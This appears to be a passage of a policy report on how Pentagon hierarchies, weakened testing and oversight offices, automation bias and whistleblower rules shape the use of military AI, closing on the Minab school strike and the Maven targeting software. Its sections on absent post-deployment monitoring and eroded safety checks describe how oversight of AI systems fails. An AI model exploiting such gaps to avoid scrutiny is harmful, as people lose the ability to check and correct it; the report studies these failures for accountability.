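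The incentive to increase usage is therefore in writing, and officials boast about the usage figures. There is no public case yet of a manager who kept a bad tool running to protect those figures.

### Orders that nobody can fully obey

In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) asked what Army officers do when they receive more orders than they can carry out. Both worked at the Army War College and had served as Army officers. They started from two earlier findings. A 2002 study at the college counted 297 days of mandatory training that company commanders had to fit into 256 available days. In 2012, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish everything required of them in the cycle that prepares units to deploy.

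Wong and Gerras then talked with scores of officers, from captains at two training bases to Pentagon staff and former brigade commanders. Many began by denying that they had ever sent a false report. After about 20 minutes, they usually began to hint that they had, and then they talked more freely. Squads would pick their smartest member to take an online course nine times, once for each soldier. One unit did its quarterly training on sexual assault by gathering the platoons around a radio and telling them, "Don't touch girls." Another reported for months that 90 percent of its vehicles were ready, although a captain knew they would break down if anyone tried to move them.

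Army staff at the Pentagon who received these reports said they did not trust their own compliance data, and one admitted having sent in bad numbers from the field.

Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample or count the false reports, so their study can't show how common false reporting was. One officer said that calls to evacuate the wounded were prompt and accurate because everyone knew what they were for, which suggests that a soldier would report honestly on a targeting tool that endangered the platoon. But a captain had changed a distance in a report on a possible brain injury so that his unit would not lose a lieutenant during a handover. A senior officer said that people had stopped reporting some contact with the enemy because every report required a PowerPoint slide.

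The January memo contains similar demands, such as using AI in every exercise. Logins would be hard to invent because a computer counts them, but a commander who has run out of time can easily leave a chatbot's wrong answers out of an exercise report.

False reports about checking would be more dangerous. If AI-written changes to safety-critical functions arrive faster than engineers can read them, the person who has to approve them will be tempted to sign anyway, and the signature will count as evidence that the code is safe. An engineer who objects will be contradicting a record of approvals. No one has published a case of this in a military AI program, so this is a prediction based on how officers handled other impossible orders.

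### Getting used to a known fault

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The cause was a fault that engineers had known about for years. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets sometimes let hot gas through. Engineers would work out what had gone wrong and fix it, for instance by adding heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

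After a ten-year study of the Challenger launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA had reviewed each new sign of trouble, formally accepted the risk and flown again (Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*). In her account, NASA compared the latest damage with the damage it had accepted last time, so the standard slipped a little with each flight and hardly anyone noticed. She called this the normalization of deviance, and rejected the usual story that managers had knowingly overruled the engineers to keep to a schedule.

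Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that on the evening before the launch, with a forecast of 22°F, 34 people in three places discussed the cold by telephone. Engineers from the booster manufacturer warned against flying. They were right, but the managers expected proof and the engineers didn't have enough data to provide it.

Challenger's final flight was the 25th shuttle launch, and the 24 safe flights before it were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still be a 38 percent chance that the first 24 would all be safe (0.96^24). Similarly, 24 successful operations are weak evidence that a targeting tool is reliable. If the supplier replaces the model every month, some of that evidence comes from versions no longer in use.

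Patriot is the closest military parallel, because testers kept finding that it misidentified aircraft and the Army kept using it. With newer AI, an objector may have even less data than NASA's engineers, who recovered the boosters and could see the burn marks. If targeting software mislabels a building and a strike destroys it, perhaps nobody on the attacking side ever inspects the ruins, and the fault stays unknown.

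Secrecy also weakens objections. Vaughan also found that separate groups at NASA kept knowledge to themselves, and that people explained away unwelcome test results (AHRQ PSNet (2005)). Classified programs separate people on purpose, so an analyst who sees Maven mislabel the same kind of roof every week may have no way of learning that another command has the same problem.

Vaughan's explanation fits badly with the idea that managers weigh their share of the blame, since the managers she described honestly thought the shuttle was safe to fly. Both could happen in the same program. But punishing careless managers would do little to prevent honest mistakes, which requires someone outside the program to compare each new fault with the original standard.

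### Why people keep quiet

The booster engineers spoke up, but many people in their position don't. Researchers who study what they call employee voice usually explain this silence by saying that speaking up looks dangerous or pointless.

Wong and Gerras heard officers describe both the risk of honest reporting and its pointlessness. "We're all kind of vultures," one officer said of what happens to the person who tells the truth while the Army is shrinking. Another described a commander who honestly reports that 85 percent of the troops finished a course and looks worse than every other commander, all of whom reported 100 percent. As for pointlessness, an officer who had made hundreds of slides about incidents in the field had no idea where any of them went. These officers were talking mainly about routine reports, and a soldier who fears for the platoon may be more willing to speak up.

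The GenAI.mil users' fear of retaliation and the Army under secretary's remark about memos suggest that something similar has happened with AI. In September 2026, Graham reported, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." He was presumably thinking of China, not of service members' doubts about a chatbot. Still, a major who wants to postpone a rollout by a month might hesitate to raise it with a superior who has just read that remark.

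No one can say how many people have kept quiet, because keeping quiet leaves no record. The known objectors are probably an unusual group, and some of them, such as Gabriele Chiulli, had jobs that included finding fault.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias acts earlier than the other causes because it reduces the number of objections people raise. An operator who believes a wrong answer from an AI system sees no reason to object.

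In the largest experiment on this in a military setting, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed pictures of airplanes to 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and asked whether each plane was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more with parts of the plane hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could switch answers. Some advisers were described as extensively tested and trained, others as still being tested and trained.

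People switched 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI switched about 20 percent of the time, those with some knowledge 25 percent, and those who knew most 16 percent. Trust seems to be highest among people who know a little, which is worrying for a workforce that mostly got its official chatbot within the past year. Confidence also mattered, as people who had got every practice round right switched less often than those who had got them all wrong. Switching isn't always a mistake, though, since someone who switches on good advice is using the tool properly.

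Kahn and colleagues then gave the task to 236 Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment, looking at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as age and knowledge of AI.

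The cadets also switched more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when testing was unfinished (4.6 percent). The civilians barely reacted to the difference. If officers do adjust their trust in this way, they need to know what the testers found. They can't learn this when a test is waived or its report stays in the program office.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that people distrust AI more often than they trust it too much. This probably overstates the distrust, because the count seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and no reason to switch. The cadets' 516 trials are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524).

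The experiment has other limits. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a little course credit. No superior had ordered them to use the AI, and no lives depended on their answers. The civilians did the task in 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot. The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, another common form of automation bias.

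An order could matter more than an individual's judgment. Kahn and colleagues write that if, under standard procedures, troops must trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions higher up. Horowitz and Kahn note that the Patriot missile system had something of this problem, since established practice favored its automated settings. A more accurate tool can also make people less careful. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

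### When the hierarchy resists AI instead

Hierarchies also defeat people who want new technology. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* describes the Pentagon as "stuck in experimentation mode" with commercial AI, even where the technology has proven results. According to an article from the U.S. Army War College, generative AI will remain underused unless lower levels experiment with it, much as Billy Mitchell did with air power. Mitchell is an awkward model, because the Army court-martialed him in 1925 after he accused its leaders of neglecting aviation. An enthusiast who contradicts his superiors can fare as badly as a skeptic. The position of senior leaders seems to matter most, and since 2025 they have favored adoption.

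Operators can also stop using a tool they distrust, as the Air Force sergeant who put off using GenAI.mil did, and as the Apache units did when they left their Shadow drones behind. This protects the unit immediately and requires no one's approval. But the program office sees only low usage and may respond with another poster promoting the tool, and the next unit gets the same tool with the same fault.

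Low use may also have nothing to do with safety. A commentary in DefenseScoop attributes it to the clunky workarounds people need to fit GenAI.mil into their daily work. Quiet avoidance also can't be the general rule, because in July 2026 the Army had to bring back limits on tokens, the fragments of text by which suppliers meter AI use, after troops used up their allowances faster than expected (Hale, 2026, *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage*). Many of them probably use AI because it helps. CNAS (2026) reports that defense employees describe finishing in minutes tasks that used to take days or weeks.

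Rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as following it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Some officers seek out complaints, as the commanders who pressed for a simpler login on the Army's new network did. Hetrick's team built its cyber agent in a tent at Fort Campbell, next to the officers who would use it, MeriTalk reported. An officer there who sees the agent make a mistake can tell the programmer directly, without going through several headquarters. But Hetrick's examples were all of work that got faster, so it is hard to know what his team would do with a complaint that meant giving up the tool.

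## Which offices can still delay or stop a system?

An operator whose complaint would slow a program usually needs help from an official who can withhold approval. Officials whose power comes from a statute are harder to bypass, because the Barrier Removal Board can't waive statutes. But the Pentagon has weakened some of these checks by cutting staff, which doesn't require a waiver.

| Check | Legal basis | What it can block | Could the board waive it? | Strength in late 2026 |
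|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Statute for the largest programs, policy for others | Full production, until testing is complete | Only tests that policy alone requires | Much weaker |
| Security authorizing officials | Statute for the duty, policy for the procedure | Use on a military network | Parts of the procedure | Real power, but fewer officials and less time |
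| Lawyers' weapons review | Mostly policy, plus the law of war | An unlawful weapon | Perhaps the review, but not the law | Under pressure |
| Senior review under directive 3000.09 | Policy | Some autonomous weapons | Probably | Strong on paper, but due for revision |
| Civilian harm teams | Partly statute, partly policy | Nothing directly | Only the parts that rest on policy | Much weaker |
| Responsible AI Division | Department memos and plans | Nothing directly | There is little to waive | Weak |

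### The director of operational testing

Congress created the director's office in 1983, after deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle and the failure of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports directly to the defense secretary, not to any program manager.

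By law, the largest weapons programs can't go beyond low-rate production until they have finished operational testing and the director of operational test and evaluation has reported the results to the secretary of defense and Congress. The director can delay a program by refusing to approve an inadequate test plan. But the secretary can order full production despite a damning report, and Congress would then have to refuse the money to stop the program, as it did with the IVAS headset.

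This rule suits tanks better than software. A factory builds tanks one at a time, but a command can install a new targeting model in every headquarters within days, so it may be hard to say when "full production" began. Many AI purchases are also too small for the rule to apply.

In May 2025 Hegseth told the office to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that it lost about 74 percent of its staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget. Hegseth justified the cuts as a way to save money.

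A year later, Congress's auditors at GAO examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. Action officers, who each follow particular programs, told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and they lost some of their secure rooms for classified work.

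The office oversaw 173 programs in 2025. POGO counted 99 programs that the office had dropped, including the operational testing of the Army's new rifle. The staff cuts may not explain every removal, because GAO found that several factors had led the office to shorten its list.

The biggest gap in oversight of AI may be in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and for weapons that are nearly ready to field. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of these efforts, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110, as Scanlon reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Action officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests. If they are right, a program manager can avoid those tests without the Barrier Removal Board by choosing this route, where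 they aren't required.

GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programs and whether the director has enough authority over staffing. As of June 2026, the office was analyzing its workload in response to questions from Congress.

By August the office had also restricted its annual reports to people with a Pentagon access card, although Military Times notes that the law requires it to publish them online. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable, since a chatbot can combine hundreds of scattered findings much faster than a person can, but some of the reports had been online for years and China has presumably kept copies. Service members have access cards, so an operator can still look up a weapon's test record, but independent experts and voters can't.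 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation by August 26.

### How testing could be both faster and better

Testing can delay a program because the tests are slow or because testers arrive late and find problems when the design is expensive to change. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early, test repeatedly in small steps, and keep asking users for feedback. They also use digital twins, virtual copies of a product that engineers update with data from the real one.

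If a tester helps plan the purchase of the Army base's drone defense, she can ask for access to the raw camera data before anyone signs the contract. If she joins two years later, the contractor may charge extra for the data or refuse to provide it. Testers of a real system, the Air Force's T-7A training jet, had trouble getting data in time, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*.

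GAO found some of the companies' practices in the policies for software and urgent purchases, but they were largely missing from the policies for major and middle-tier programs, which account for most spending on weapons. GAO made 13 recommendations to change this. The Pentagon and the services agreed with seven, partly agreed with five, and rejected one.

The Navy rejected GAO's recommendation that it require test plans to include an agreed process for collecting feedback from users. It plans only to recommend that program managers invite fleet representatives to their testing groups. An agreed process might at least have established who had to answer the four sailors who warned about the Navy's drone boats.

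All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026. The Pentagon and the services expected to finish most of the changes by the end of 2026 or 2027, and one set by January 2028. Hegseth wanted drones in every squad by the end of 2026, so many of the weapons may arrive before the improved rules for testing them.

### Security officials

Authorizing officials can refuse a system an authority to operate or withdraw it later, which makes them one of the few checks that can stop ordinary office software as well as weapons. The Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive a form, a scan or a waiting period that only the Pentagon's own instructions require, but it couldn't waive the statutory duty to secure the system. That limit may matter less than it seems, because the Pentagon can also reassign the decision. Hegseth has already let colonels approve small drones for their own units, and the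 Army has cut its network-level authorizing officials to about seven. A refusal is easier to defend if the official identifies a particular weakness, as Gabriele Chiulli did with the missing activity logs. One based on a general worry about AI would be easy to escalate and overrule.

### Military lawyers and weapons reviews

Military lawyers review new weapons before the Pentagon buys them and advise commanders on individual strikes. In a weapons review, they ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a military target. A drone that can't tell soldiers from farmers might fail the last test if it chose its own targets. Software that only proposes targets may not count as a weapon and so might never go through this review.

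The United States has not ratified the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its members to review new weapons. US weapons reviews are based mainly on the Pentagon's own directives. The board might therefore be able to waive a review, but a waiver wouldn't make an unlawful weapon lawful, and a commander who used such a weapon could still be committing a crime.

Advice to commanders has better protection, because statutes forbid anyone in the department to interfere with military lawyers' independent legal advice. But the statutes don't require a commander to take the advice or to leave the lawyers in their posts. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said that he didn't want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. That September he approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration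 judges. Nobody has shown that either decision changed the review of an AI system, but a lawyer about to object to a system will probably remember the dismissals.

For lawyers who review targets, time may be a bigger problem than independence. US forces generated and prioritized roughly 1,000 targets in the first day of the campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many lawyers can work in parallel, and some targets will have been familiar from earlier planning. But a lawyer working at that pace can hardly do more than check the paperwork and ask an occasional question, which leaves little chance to examine the evidence that a building is a barracks.

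### The directive on autonomous weapons

The senior review under Directive 3000.09 is the only check covered here that lets a single official block an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. But the review is just department policy, so the defense secretary can rewrite it.

The deputy secretary's waiver for urgent military needs doesn't cover the legal review. The Barrier Removal Board might also be able to waive the senior review. Its authority over non-statutory requirements seems broad enough, though an official could argue that the directive's own limited waiver should take precedence. Michael runs the board and also votes in the review before development, so he would be asking his colleagues to give up a veto that he shares. The other two officials, who rank equal to or above him, might object.

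Congress can't veto weapons that pass review, but it has made the Pentagon report to it. The defense act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive within 30 days, and the next year's act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports come too late to stop a weapon that troops already have, but they give a committee something specific to ask about.

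It is unclear whether the Pentagon met Trump's September deadline for updating the directive. A revision could weaken the directive, but it could also strengthen it, for example by requiring new tests when a supplier replaces the model inside a weapon. Anyone relying on the directive would need to check which version applies.

### Civilian harm teams

Civilian harm specialists help commanders find out where civilians live, work and shelter, and investigate reports of deaths after a strike. They can catch errors that a software test would miss. Suppose Maven labels a clinic as a barracks because an old database lists it that way. An engineer may find no fault in the software, but a specialist who knows the town can point out that the soldiers left years ago.

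Congress has required the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. A 2023 department instruction sets out most of the daily work. Civilian protection specialists can't veto a strike or a purchase, so their influence depends on whether they are included in the discussion and whether the commander listens.

In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the center and the policy office that dealt with civilian harm. Only Congress can repeal the law that established the center, and the Barrier Removal Board has no power over that law. But an office can exist in law and still have too few people to review a target list. The January 2026 memo will probably increase the number of target lists.

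### The office for responsible AI

The Pentagon also has a small office that deals only with whether the department's AI is safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, is the most detailed public account of how that office has fared.

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to putting its ethical principles into practice. A May 2021 memo from the deputy secretary set out six tenets on matters such as oversight, testing and training. A 2022 plan divided them into 64 pieces of work. The plan was based on the expectation that people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it, so it was never intended to slow AI down.

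By April 2026, 29 of the 64 pieces of work were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Responsible AI Division, part of the CDAO, had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts as of February. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the CDAO was being restructured. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by then, about 126 for each person in the division. Each service and agency does most of the work of inspecting these uses itself, but the division's three people have to advise everyone who does it.

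The services and agencies were supposed to help each other through a Responsible AI Working Council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a guide to generative AI. Four organizations told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that cooperation could have eased. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the Air Force had trouble getting advice from others while building its own system of oversight. The council now meets again, but it has no charter specifying who must do what or how often it must meet, so GAO warned that it could lapse again.

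GAO also asked 10 services, agencies and commands about one AI project each, such as software that recognizes targets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) dates the survey to the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's AI strategy, so the strategy can't have caused the gaps the survey found. Every organization had taken at least one step to oversee its project, and nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. But four said none of their project's requirements matched the responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment.

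The answers about monitoring are worrying, even though some of these projects were at an early stage and ten cases can't represent 378. If nobody monitors a targeting tool after deployment, its accuracy may fall unnoticed when the enemy repaints its trucks, and the first objection may come from a soldier who has already acted on a wrong answer. The Marine Corps also reported that responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, where much of the targeting work happens. The Air Force complained that suppliers revealed too little about the data and algorithms in their models.

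Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, explained the division's weakness in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). She pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, which doesn't have the force of a department instruction. A program manager who ignores a tenet isn't breaking a binding rule, so the Barrier Removal Board has nothing to waive. The Pentagon has been slow to issue binding rules. The DoD Inspector General found that two documents meant to set the Pentagon's AI policy were still drafts in June 2024, more than two years after the deputy secretary ordered work on it.

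The division also lost rank. Until August 2025 the head of the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary. The office now comes under Michael, whose job includes removing obstacles to AI. That could help if he wants careful evaluation, since he has the authority to demand it. But if the division disagrees with him about a project, it has to appeal over his head to the deputy secretary. GAO adds that Hegseth's strategy has changed what responsible AI means. The Pentagon is now also required to use models without supplier restrictions that could limit lawful military use, a requirement that concerns who controls the model rather than how reliable it is.

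GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email but had done neither by October 22, only eight days after publication. GAO also wants Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, these would make the department define the roles of its organizations that work together on AI and set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. In 2023, GAO had found that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify its AI workers.

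A charter and seven more staff would make the division more useful to program managers who want its advice, but wouldn't let it stop those who don't. The Pentagon has left an AI body's authority unclear before. When it set up a more senior AI council in 2022, Greg Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, asked in FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body* which issues the council would decide and which it would only advise on.

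### What one person can do

A service member whose commander and program office have ignored a warning can go to an inspector general. The Pentagon, the services and many commands have one. Inspectors general can interview people, demand documents and publish findings, but they can't order a program to stop. Their findings can still matter a great deal, as the warning about wasted money on the IVAS headset did. The law lets the defense secretary halt an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect information such as war plans, but Congress must then be notified.

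On September 30, 2025, Hegseth told generals and admirals that he was overhauling the complaint system. He promised to end frivolous, anonymous and repeated complaints. He said people had used the system as a weapon against their commanders, and that investigations that found nothing had held up careers for months or years. His changes included faster decisions on whether a complaint is credible.

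Critics, including Democrats in Congress and groups that support whistleblowers, replied that people would be afraid to report misconduct if they had to give their names. They also pointed out that the inspector general was then investigating Hegseth over his use of the messaging app Signal to discuss strikes in Yemen. Both sides were thinking mainly of complaints about people, such as a commander who bullies his staff. Slow investigations of innocent officers are unjust, and a quick answer would also help someone who has reported a dangerous machine.

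The changes could hinder complaints about software more than other complaints. An investigator may be able to judge a complaint about an unfair promotion from a few documents, but may need weeks of logs to tell whether a complaint that software mislabels one roof in fifty is credible. A sergeant who reports the same fault three times may be a nuisance, but she may also be reporting three separate occurrences. Several GenAI.mil users were willing to describe its problems only anonymously.

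Hegseth's speech didn't change the statutes that protect whistleblowers. One of them, section 1034 of Title 10, forbids anyone to restrict a service member's lawful communication with a member of Congress or an inspector general, or to retaliate for it. It also protects reports through the chain of command about lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A general complaint that a chatbot is bad would probably not qualify, but a report that it gave the wrong torque setting for a named helicopter part on four dates has a much better chance.

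Section 4701 gives similar protection to employees of defense contractors, such as an engineer at a company that supplies a targeting tool. The engineer must first complain to the inspector general, and can go to court if the Pentagon denies relief or takes too long. Neither law generally protects someone who gives a document to a reporter, and classified information may go only to people who are cleared to receive it. The laws protect people who report a fault, but they don't suspend use of the system, so a sergeant who has reported one must usually keep using the system while she waits for an answer.

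Congress has the most power of any of these recipients, because it can refuse money or turn a department policy into law. It also has its own investigators, including the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which accepts reports of waste and abuse from anyone. But a committee has to care about the problem. On September 21, 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that the Pentagon and other agencies seemed to have put rapid adoption and experiments ahead of effective governance. All three are Democrats, who are in the minority, and the majority party controls hearings and subpoenas. A sergeant who has kept a good log of a system's errors would do better to send it to members of both parties.

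## What went wrong in the strike on the school in Minab?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US records still listed the site as a military facility, although it had been a school for years and an American analyst had reportedly noted changes there in 2019. Planners used the Maven software to prepare the day's targets, but the public evidence suggests the strike resulted from an outdated record that neither the software nor the people who reviewed the target caught.

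The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so outsiders know the findings only at second hand. Officials who took part described them anonymously to Bloomberg, in an account the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, but said there were limits on what they could share. On November 22, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic, still described the causes as undisclosed.

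### How a school stayed in the records as a base

The school building once stood inside a military compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Military Times reported in March that Amnesty International had used satellite images to establish that the wall separating the school from the compound was built between 2013 and 2016. In Bloomberg's images, the walls and separate entrances appear finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and was active on social media. But a Guard naval installation stood less than 100 yards away, so an analyst who glanced at the area would have seen a military site beside the school.

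One US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times. The analyst recorded remarks about them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, which targeting staff rely on. Nobody has published the remarks. The analyst may have identified a school or only mentioned new construction, which would have been easier to ignore even if the remarks had reached targeting staff.

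The old classification stayed in the main database for at least six more years. CNN's sources, whom Military Times cites, said Central Command took its coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bloomberg's sources gave a consistent account, but both outlets rely on anonymous people who may have seen the same documents.

### How Maven helps build a target list

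Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and shows them in one place. It then classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages for people to review. According to Military Times, Anthropic's Claude runs inside Maven, where it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

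A draft justification helps a lawyer who has hundreds of targets to review. But if the draft is based on a record that lists a school as a naval facility, the lawyer will be reading a well-written argument for striking a school. It is unclear what Maven drafted for the Minab site, if anything.

Planners used to spend hours listing proposed targets and checking how each one fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in several minutes with Maven, the officials told Bloomberg. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express.

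Reports differ on how many targets came from the software. The Washington Post, which Military Times cites, reported that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, while US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry attribute roughly 1,000 targets to Maven and Claude. Some targets probably came from older war plans, so hundreds seems more likely, but nobody has published a breakdown.

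A 2024 Bloomberg report cited Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects with 60 percent accuracy, well below the rate for human analysts, and with less than 30 percent accuracy in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old, and they measure object recognition, whereas the mistake at Minab was in the record of what the building was for. Maven could still have recommended the school even if it had identified every truck and building correctly.

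An Air Force experiment from 2021 is a closer parallel to what happened at Minab. A targeting AI was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, but its confidence score was 90 percent. Daniel Simpson, then a major general, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the Air Force's training data. The people who reviewed the target at Minab also seem to have been confident and wrong because of the data they were given.

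### The rush to approve a thousand targets

In late February, just after talks with Iran collapsed, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Pentagon officials had to find strikes that would paralyze Iran's military before it could respond, and to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

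Five days of round-the-clock work would have allowed about seven minutes per target. Several teams could work at once, but seven minutes is still too short for an analyst to find out what a building has been used for since 2013.

The Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list because it can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other possible targets. The site still had its old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

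The site then went through the military's "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to launching a weapon. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally taken part in this process. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout.

It is less surprising that so many people approved the same mistake if they all relied on the same record. Suppose, for illustration, that five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing that a record is wrong. If each of them looks for separate evidence, the error gets past all five only about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). If all five read the same record, the later reviewers add very little to the first, and the error may get through nearly half the time.

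Civilian harm specialists might have used other evidence, but none reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The officials also said there had been a decision not to involve such teams in planning. Review by these teams was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The team would normally have checked for civilians and suggested less risky ways to strike.

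Bloomberg's account leaves open whether such a review would have raised doubts about the school. A specialist who mapped civilian life around the naval installation would probably have found the school, which had its own website. But one person could not have done this for 1,000 targets in a few days, so the review would have required a larger team or a much shorter list.

### How many people died

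Reported death tolls differ by source and date. In March, Military Times reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in early April the general prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156. The prosecutor counted 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of one of the teachers.

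Drop Site News interviewed parents, teachers and first responders and also put the toll at 156 or more, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Its count of children may differ from the prosecutor's because of three children whose remains have not been found. In November, The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) still reported a higher toll of up to 168 dead, and 72news.ru reported more than 170.

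The prosecutor's figure is probably the best. It is later than the March count and lists the victims by group, though it comes from an official of a government at war with the United States.

### What the UN investigators concluded

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces hit the school and that the strike was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the investigators found no evidence of military use of the school. They reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports center in Lamerd. Central Command had said in March that it launched no strikes into Lamerd that day.

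"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The mission's report is also not binding, though it could help a later prosecution, according to Hindustan Times.

According to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately. This explanation for the strike differs somewhat from the old classification, but both could be true, because a planner who already believes that a building belongs to the Guard will easily believe that a commander is inside.

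The mission also concluded that the failure "went beyond negligence", because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. This is harder to reconcile with what Bloomberg heard. If reviewers were highly confident that the site was military, they may not have seen any particular risk at Minab. But their superiors could have known that some records were years old and that there was little time to check them, and the mission may have meant this kind of knowledge. The Pentagon's report might help settle this if it covers what commanders knew about the state of the database.

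The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. The officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel had known within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible. But President Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it, and in July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

### Was it the people, the data or the software?

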